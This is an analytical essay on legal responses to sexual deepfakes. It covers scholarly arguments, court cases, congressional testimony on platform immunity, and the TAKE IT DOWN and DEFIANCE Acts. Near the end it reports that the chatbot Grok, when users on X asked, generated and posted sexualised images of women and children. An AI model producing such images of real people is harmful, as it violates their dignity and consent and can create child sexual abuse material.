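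That dispute exposes a gap in the essay's argument from deception. Franks and Waldman call deepfakes "a form of deliberately deceptive speech", but the Reddit forum's users knew the videos were fake. The argument therefore covers only fakes that someone passes off as real. Their other argument, that such images cannot be answered, applies to the forum too. Lack of consent is thus a firmer basis than deceit for a law against sexual deepfakes.

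### Who loses their voice

Franks and Waldman reverse the third belief, arguing that failing to regulate sexual deepfakes silences vulnerable people more than regulation would. Makers use photographs and recordings that women have shared, which gives every woman a reason to share less. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub said she censored herself after a sexual deepfake of her spread. According to George, everyone in Rousay's study had withdrawn from online life or held back there. People who agree to take part in such research may have suffered more than most, so the finding shows that silencing happens but not how often.

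In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

Franks and Waldman concede that American officials have used speech laws against minorities and dissenters. They mention the Sedition Acts, schools that punished students for protesting against the Vietnam War, and the Post Office's attempt to keep a gay magazine out of the mail, which the Supreme Court stopped in 1958. They deny that this record makes a fair law impossible. That reasoning, they say, would also prevent the state from punishing rape, because men long used the criminal law to subjugate women.

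Civil libertarians also argue that powerful people will use any speech law to their advantage. Franks and Waldman answer that powerful people also benefit when there is no law, because online majorities can harass a woman until she leaves. They conclude that resistance to regulation is conservative, despite its reputation, and that "failing to act means siding with the oppressor."

The comparison with rape shows that past abuse does not settle the question, but it does not show that a new speech law is unlikely to be abused. That risk depends on the law's wording, which the essay leaves open. The conclusion is also hasty, because a person can oppose one criminal statute and still want victims to be able to sue, or want the police to enforce existing laws.

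### The civil-libertarian case

Franks and Waldman's main opponent is Nadine Strossen, who led the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) from 1991 to 2008. In her 2018 book *HATE: Why We Should Resist It with Free Speech, Not Censorship*, Strossen argues that the state may punish speech that directly causes specific, serious and imminent harm, but not speech that officials or the public merely find hateful. In earlier work on pornography she pointed to Canada, where the Supreme Court in 1992 redefined obscenity around harm to women, as some feminists had urged. Toronto police soon used the law against a gay bookshop that sold a lesbian magazine. However, Strossen was not writing about sexual images of people who had refused consent, which fit her exception for harmful speech better than most speech does.

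In February 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published *We Don't Need New Laws for Faked Videos, We Already Have Them* by its civil liberties director, David Greene. He pointed to existing laws on extortion, harassment, defamation and false light, which is a claim for recklessly giving a harmful false impression of someone.

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron consider much the same list and are less satisfied with it. Victims often cannot identify the maker, or find that he lives abroad or has no money. A lawsuit is expensive and draws attention to the video. The police can investigate, but local forces often lack the training and drop complaints of online abuse.

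Civil libertarians have mostly objected to how legislators draft the laws on genuine images. When the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the state's law in 2020, the ACLU of Minnesota told the court that the case involved both free speech and privacy, and sided with the defendant. Publishers and press photographers also filed a brief. According to Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*, they objected that prosecutors did not have to prove intent to harm, and that someone could commit the crime by being merely negligent about whether the person pictured had consented. Most states with such laws did require intent to harm. Citron and Franks had opposed that requirement since 2014, because many distributors do not intend to hurt the victim.

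### Two ways to argue for a law

Chesney and Citron share more of the civil libertarians' fears than Franks and Waldman do. They oppose a general ban on deepfakes, partly because the technology has good uses. They would also worry about a ban limited to intentionally deceptive fakes that caused serious harm, because a prosecutor could use it against parodies of politicians he supported. This worry is close to the third belief that Franks and Waldman call a delusion.

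Chesney and Citron also think a general ban would fail in court, because of *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime. No single opinion won a majority. As they explain, four justices would allow punishment of lies told to cause a legally recognised harm. Two more would allow laws against harmful lies if the laws did not disproportionately damage free speech. The three dissenters would have denied protection to harmful lies that served no legitimate purpose. Chesney and Citron conclude that the decision leaves room for narrow laws against, for instance, fraud, defamation and threats.

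A sexual deepfake could fall under several such laws. Someone who uses one to harass a woman may violate the federal cyberstalking statute, which carries up to five years in prison. Citron adds that whether someone took part in a pornographic film is verifiable. Judges can settle that question without ruling on whether political claims are true, so the risk of partisan enforcement is smaller.

Like Chesney and Citron, Franks and Waldman want "well-crafted policies" rather than a ban on everything fake, so the two pairs differ less over laws than over reasons. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* rests partly on the hope that lies will provoke rebuttals and renew respect for the truth, and Franks and Waldman think that hope is mistaken. If they are right, it is also mistaken for political lies, and their argument would support much wider controls than the ones they ask for. Chesney and Citron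 avoid that problem by keeping the general rule and fitting sexual deepfakes into its exceptions.

### What the courts decided

Judges have upheld laws on nonconsensual pornography in the cautious way Chesney and Citron favoured. The facts of *People v. Austin*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019, were unfavourable to the state. Bethany Austin discovered through a shared account that her fiancé was exchanging messages and nude pictures with a neighbour. After the couple separated, he told relatives and friends that she was crazy and no longer did the housework. She wrote a letter giving her side and attached the messages and four of the pictures, and prosecutors charged her with a felony.

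The court upheld the law by five votes to two. It declined the state's request to declare such images a new category of unprotected speech and instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a law that restricts little more speech than necessary. The majority did not apply the strictest test because the law depended on how someone obtained and shared a picture rather than on its message, and because it concerned purely private matters. The judges compared it to laws protecting medical records and drew repeatedly on the work of Citron and Franks. A dissenting judge suggested letting victims sue instead, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019). The US Supreme Court declined to hear Austin's appeal.

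Michael Casillas, a less sympathetic defendant, used an ex-girlfriend's password to get into her online storage, where he obtained a video of her having sex with another man. He threatened to release it, then sent it to 44 people and posted it online. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the state's law covered some protected speech, but unanimously upheld it under strict scrutiny, which few speech laws survive, because the harm was grave and the law was narrow. The law covered only intentional sharing and exempted matters such as medical treatment and images of public interest. The court wrote that anyone unsure about consent could "simply ask permission."

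Both cases involved genuine images, and only part of the reasoning applies to deepfakes. The findings about harm and the emphasis on consent still apply, but the comparison with medical records does not, because a deepfake discloses no record. The Minnesota law applied only if the sharer had reason to know that the person depicted expected privacy when the image was obtained or created, which is hard to say of a fake made from public Instagram photos. Minnesota's legislature passed a separate law on sexual deepfakes in 2023.

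Federal appeals courts have ruled on child-pornography cases involving images closer to sexual deepfakes. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex. The Eighth Circuit treated the picture as protected speech but upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where the defendant used his grandchildren's faces, the Fifth Circuit held that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures. Both courts accepted that a false image can injure a real child even if nobody has physically abused that child. This supports Franks and Waldman's point about dignity, although judges allow the state more room to protect children than adults.

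### Who the victims are

The first large count matched the forecast that most victims would be women. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. On the pornographic sites it examined, every person depicted was a woman, and George notes that 99 percent of them worked in entertainment. George also cites a 2023 count of at least 244,625 pornographic deepfakes, more than 113,000 of them uploaded in the first nine months of that year. In separate 2023 figures from the company Security Hero, women made up 99 percent of those depicted.

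Such counts include only what makers post on public sites. They leave out images that pass between classmates, which became far more common once a single photograph was enough to make a deepfake. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew someone who had been the target of a sexual deepfake, and one in 17 had been a target themselves. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year.

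The share of victims who are female is probably lower than 99 percent once private images are counted. Two figures that Franks and Waldman cite for genuine images show why: 378 of 396 posts on one "revenge porn" site over 28 days showed women, but in a 2017 CCRI survey of Americans, women were only 1.7 times as likely as men to have been victims. Public sites cater to an audience that wants images of women, while surveys also count images used for blackmail or bullying, where boys and men are more often the targets. Chesney and Citron predicted only that most victims would be female, and the share in public material is well above a simple majority.

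### Franks's later work on free speech

Franks later challenged the First Amendment itself. In a 2021 Boston Globe article, she proposed rewriting it to give people freedom of expression "subject to responsibility for abuses." In *Fearless Speech* (2024), she argued that American law protects reckless speech, which endangers other people, to the detriment of fearless speech, in which someone takes a risk by telling the truth to the powerful. Someone has to decide which speech is reckless and which is fearless, and civil libertarians do not trust officials to do it.

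Franks has come to share some of that distrust. In April 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them. CCRI, with Franks still its president, welcomed the criminal provision but warned that the removal requirement was "highly susceptible to misuse."

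## Citron's June 2019 testimony and the responsibility of platforms

Citron testified about three weeks after a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi drew millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. YouTube deleted the video, while Facebook labelled it false and limited its spread. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, feared that deepfakes would do more harm in the 2020 election. He opened the hearing by playing several deepfakes, including one of a journalist's cloned voice talking to the journalist's mother.

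Citron testified alongside Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI; David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who had started DARPA's programme for detecting manipulated media; and Clint Watts, who studied foreign influence campaigns at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The hearing was about national security, but Citron began with what had happened to a reporter in India.

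### Rana Ayyub and Noelle Martin

Rana Ayyub writes about government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. In April 2018, after she published a provocative article, a sexual deepfake of her spread through WhatsApp and social media. Ayyub told Citron that it reached millions of phones. According to the hearing transcript, the next day people threatened her with rape, posted her home address and suggested that she was available for sex. In her written statement, Citron adds that Ayyub could not write for weeks and could barely eat. Ayyub still feared that anyone who photographed her in public might use the picture to make another fake.

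The written statement also describes Noelle Martin, an Australian who had posted ordinary photos of herself while in high school. Someone put her face into pornographic images and published them with her address and phone number. A deepfake video followed, and the police told her they could do nothing.

Representative Denny Heck asked whether an attack like the one on Ayyub would be a crime in the United States. Citron said it might count as cyberstalking, but that this offence requires repeated acts by the same person. In a mob attack, one person posts a screenshot, another adds the address, and a third writes "I am available." Heck concluded that whoever started it would probably escape prosecution, and Citron agreed. Prosecutors could still charge people who sent threats, if they could find them, but existing law did not cover the video that set off the attack. Less than three weeks later,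 Virginia's law on nonconsensual pornography began to cover fakes.

### From the maker to the platform

Citron told the committee that few victims can afford to sue, and that many deepfake makers are out of reach or have no money. In her written statement, she added that lawyers would have a reason to take cases for a share of the winnings if victims could sue the platforms, which have money and are easy to find.

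She expected little from existing criminal law. A few states had laws against criminal defamation or harmful impersonation, and the federal impersonation law she mentioned covered only people who posed as government officials. She and Franks were drafting a model statute against harmful impersonation to fill the gap, which would cover fakes serious enough to amount to criminal defamation and exclude satire.

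Citron's free-speech defence of such a law comes from the legal scholar Helen Norton, who argues that a lie about who is speaking deprives listeners of information they need to judge what they hear, so punishing it can help public debate. This argument supports punishing a fake speech by a politician better than it supports punishing a sexual deepfake, where the harm does not depend on anyone being fooled. Citron expected the statute to have only a "modest" effect, because the law moves slowly.

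That left the platforms, which Section 230 protected. Congress passed the provision in 1996 after a court held Prodigy, an early online service, liable for defamatory comments because it had tried to filter its message boards. The ruling made it safer for a company not to filter at all. Section 230(c)(2) therefore protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith, and (c)(1) bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what others post.

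In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron argue that judges have read Section 230(c)(1) far too broadly. Courts had protected sites that republished material they knew was illegal, and sites that solicited it while making sure nobody could identify the people who posted it. Citron told the committee that operators of "revenge porn" sites were right to call themselves immune. That was slightly too sweeping, because in 2016 a California appeals court denied Section 230 protection to Kevin Bollaert, whose site had required users to supply their victims' names and other personal details. An operator who only gave users a place to post the pictures was much safer.

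### Conditional immunity

When Representative Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, asked how Congress could write a better law, Citron immediately proposed wording under which Section 230(c)(1) would protect only a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices." She had developed the idea with Benjamin Wittes in 2017. The version in *Deep Fakes* would require a platform to show that it had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses.

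If a woman sues a platform over a sexual deepfake that a user posted, Section 230 currently lets the platform have the case dismissed at the start in most cases. Under Citron's proposal, the platform would first have to show that its practices were reasonable. The court would look at the platform's general approach rather than its handling of this one video, so a platform with a good system could stay immune even if it mishandled her complaint. A platform that failed the test would lose its immunity, but the woman would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong.

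The proposal would thus have the most effect on sites that exist for abuse. It would do less for someone harmed by one bad decision at a company that usually behaves well.

Representative Peter Welch thought Citron was saying that the law should treat platforms as publishers. She interrupted to correct him because she associated publisher status with strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm even when it has been careful. She wanted careful platforms to keep their immunity, and said that some companies' existing practices might be good enough.

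Nunes objected that everything would depend on the definition of "reasonable." Citron replied that courts define it all the time, because negligence law is based on that standard. She said the law often first protects a new industry from liability, then goes too far by imposing strict liability once the harm becomes clear, and finally settles on negligence. She added that platforms had spent a decade developing moderation practices, and that she had advised Twitter and Facebook throughout that time.

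Her answer shows that courts can apply the standard, but doing so could be expensive. Whether a company acted reasonably depends on facts, so a platform might have to hand over documents and go to trial to win a case that it can now end with a single motion. A small site might delete anything that drew a complaint rather than take that risk. Industry practice can also get worse. Citron sat on Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which was dissolved in December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

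Chesney and Citron anticipated that platforms might delete too much and proposed several safeguards. The amendment would expire unless Congress renewed it, and platforms would have to report what they removed and how much of that work they automated, so that Congress could check for excessive deletion. The law would cap damages and let courts quickly dismiss suits meant to silence lawful speech. A victim would also have to notify the platform and give it time to respond before suing. Platforms would have to do only what the available technology allowed, so their duties would grow as it improved.

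### Pelosi and Zuckerberg

Citron told Schiff that platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down. She favoured a default rule that companies remove a video once they learn it misrepresents what someone said or did. Representative Jim Himes called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning. He worried about the effect on the tradition of satirizing politicians, who he thought "richly deserve" it, and saw a great difference between a video from Russian agents and the same video from Mad magazine. Watts also opposed removing everything synthetic, citing an Onion piece, with doctored photos, about Joe Biden washing his car in the White House driveway. He preferred that platforms send fast-spreading videos to human reviewers and label them, with priority for anything that could cause violence or affect an election.

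Nunes was more concerned about who would decide. He said platforms mostly banned conservatives, and that any filter would carry the bias of the people who built it. Citron answered that she did not want automatic filters, which could not recognise deepfakes. She wanted companies to act once someone reported a video or it began to spread widely, and to ask whether it was a false impersonation that damaged someone's reputation, regardless of the person's party.

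Representative Rick Crawford then raised the case of a deepfake in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, talked about controlling the future. Two British artists had made it with an Israeli company and posted it to test Facebook's rules. Facebook left it up. Citron thought that was right because the video was a parody and a comment on Facebook's decision about the Pelosi video. She would therefore have removed the Pelosi cheapfake and kept the Zuckerberg deepfake. The two answers are consistent if the test is whether viewers will take a video as genuine and think worse of the person in it, rather than how it was made.

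The 2026 advertisement with an artificial James Talarico is a harder case, because it used words he had really posted but showed him in a performance he never gave. Citron's default rule would seem to require platforms to remove it, although its makers could call it a dramatization of his own posts. She had also advised candidates to pledge not to use deepfakes, but the Republican Senate campaign arm evidently did not consider itself bound by that advice.

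Citron's view of the Pelosi video was advice to companies, not a prediction of what her amendment would require. A court that judged a platform's practices as a whole could easily find Facebook's labels and fact-checkers reasonable. Himes's concern about the First Amendment therefore applies less to her amendment than to the default rule, which a private company can adopt without any law.

At the end of the hearing, Schiff asked how many people who saw the Pelosi video would learn that it was fake. Clark guessed that a tiny minority would. Schiff added that people may keep a bad impression of someone even after learning the truth. If both are right, removal protects the victim better than a label that appears after most people have watched. But Clark was generalising from how fact-checks usually spread and had no figures for this video.

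### Whether platforms could do it

Doermann said that with the right hardware he could tell in about 15 or 20 minutes, with high confidence, whether a particular video was fake. The difficulty was checking everything people upload. He suggested that platforms delay posts briefly, as broadcasters delay live television, so that software could check them first. But he doubted that anyone could bring back the editorial control publishers once had. Clark agreed, and predicted that people would keep building new platforms to evade the rules.

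Clark's objection only partly answers Citron. Her amendment would strip immunity from sites built to evade the rules. But the owner of such a site may be as anonymous or as foreign as the people who make the videos, and then the victim is no better off. Heck raised the same problem with a proposal to make creators label their deepfakes. He quoted Dante's "Abandon hope, all ye who enter here" when Citron conceded that American courts could not reach foreign creators.

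Schiff's last questions were about the limits of detection. He imagined a fake recording of a phone call about a bribe, which the victim could not disprove with an alibi because the call could have taken place at any time. He asked whether the best analysis might then show only a 75 percent chance of forgery. Doermann expected such cases. Under Chesney and Citron's standard, a platform would not be at fault for missing a fake that nobody can detect, but the standard gives little guidance on what to do with a recording that is probably fake.

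### The laws Congress passed and the one it didn't

Congress has not adopted Citron's amendment. The closest idea under debate is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable measures against certain harms to children. In June 2026, the House passed a package of child-safety bills without that duty by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

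Congress gave platforms a specific task instead of weakening their immunity. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Its ban on publishing nonconsensual sexual images, real or fake, took effect at once, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. The maximum sentence for images of adults is two years. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, so the law does not require proof of intent to harm, a requirement Citron and Franks had long opposed. A single post is enough, so the person who starts an attack like the one on Ayyub can now face federal charges without having stalked anyone.

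Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to let people request the removal of such images, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) enforces this part of the law and has opened a website for complaints. It had earlier written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. According to the National Law Review, the duty applies to sites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' posts, and to those that regularly publish nonconsensual sexual images.

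The Act covers both genuine and fake images, so a platform does not have to decide which kind it has, and Schiff's 75 percent problem disappears. The deadline is stricter than anything Chesney and Citron proposed. In *Deep Fakes* they quoted an earlier article in which Citron and Wittes considered it implausible that networks with millions of posts a day could answer complaints "within a day or two." The easiest way for a platform to meet such a deadline is to remove whatever people report. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and sets no penalty for a false request.

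CCRI had much of this in mind when it warned of misuse. It expected false reports to bury genuine ones, and feared that the FTC would go easy on platforms friendly to the administration. Trump had told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. CCRI also objected to an exception in the criminal provision that seemed to let someone who appeared in an intimate image publish it without the consent of the other person shown. Franks had spent more than a decade seeking a federal criminal law of this kind, but her organisation still thought Congress had written parts of it badly. The Act includes none of the reporting or expiry rules that Chesney and Citron had suggested to detect excessive removal.

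The Act does not let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act would, and the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of her, or who requested and received one. She could recover $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. A label saying the image is fake would be no defence. Courts could award legal fees and let her use a pseudonym. These terms address Citron's points about cost and publicity, but they do not help when nobody can find the maker or he has no money. The bill then stalled in the House, where Paris Hilton was still lobbying for a vote in November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

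Almost every state now has criminal rules on deepfakes. Congress has moved more slowly to protect people against non-sexual impersonation, the subject of Citron and Franks's model statute. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would require platforms to remove AI-generated likenesses of people who had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

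### Grok, where the platform's owner also supplied the generator

In 2019, Citron treated the maker of a deepfake and the platform that hosted it as separate parties. At the end of 2025, people on X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photos of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or otherwise undressed, and Grok produced the pictures in public. Musk's company xAI had made Grok and by then also owned X.

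Musk joined in by asking for a bikini picture of himself. As reports about images of children increased, he said anyone who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt, a technology policy blog that is sharply critical of him. Police arrested several users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Victims sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user.

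Section 230 may not protect xAI, because it covers only material that someone else provides. Citron had told Schiff that the "revenge porn" operators were immune because they were not "generating, co-creating the content." A company whose program draws the picture is much closer to doing so. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar about AI-generated text during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. The courts have not settled the question, and xAI can reply that its program makes no image until a user supplies a photo and a request. If xAI loses that argument, Citron's amendment would make no difference, because the company would have no immunity to lose.

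Citron's reason for the amendment applies even more strongly to Grok than to an ordinary platform. She and Chesney wanted liability to fall on whoever could most easily prevent the harm. A host has to find fakes one at a time after people post them, while xAI could change Grok so that it refused to make them. Citron's phrase at the hearing, "content moderation practices", does not naturally describe that change, though the article's "reasonable steps" does. The hearing barely touched on the makers of such tools. When Representative Chris Stewart asked whether deepfake software should be freely available, Doermann said yes, because adversaries would get it anyway.

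The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have done little about Grok in January 2026. Its 48-hour removal rule would not take effect for another four months, and the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. Even with "nudify" services, which exist to undress people in photos, federal officials have applied the Act's rules for hosting images. In its letters to 12 such companies, the FTC warned that they seemed to have no process for removing images from their platforms and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation, but it did not accuse them of breaking the Act by generating the images.

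Minnesota banned "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to block the ban three days before it took effect. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought the company had a good case, because the law covers far more than harmful edits, including images made with consent. The legislature had ignored the careful drafting that saved its earlier law on genuine images in *State v. Casillas*. Techdirt reported that Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban before it took effect, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.
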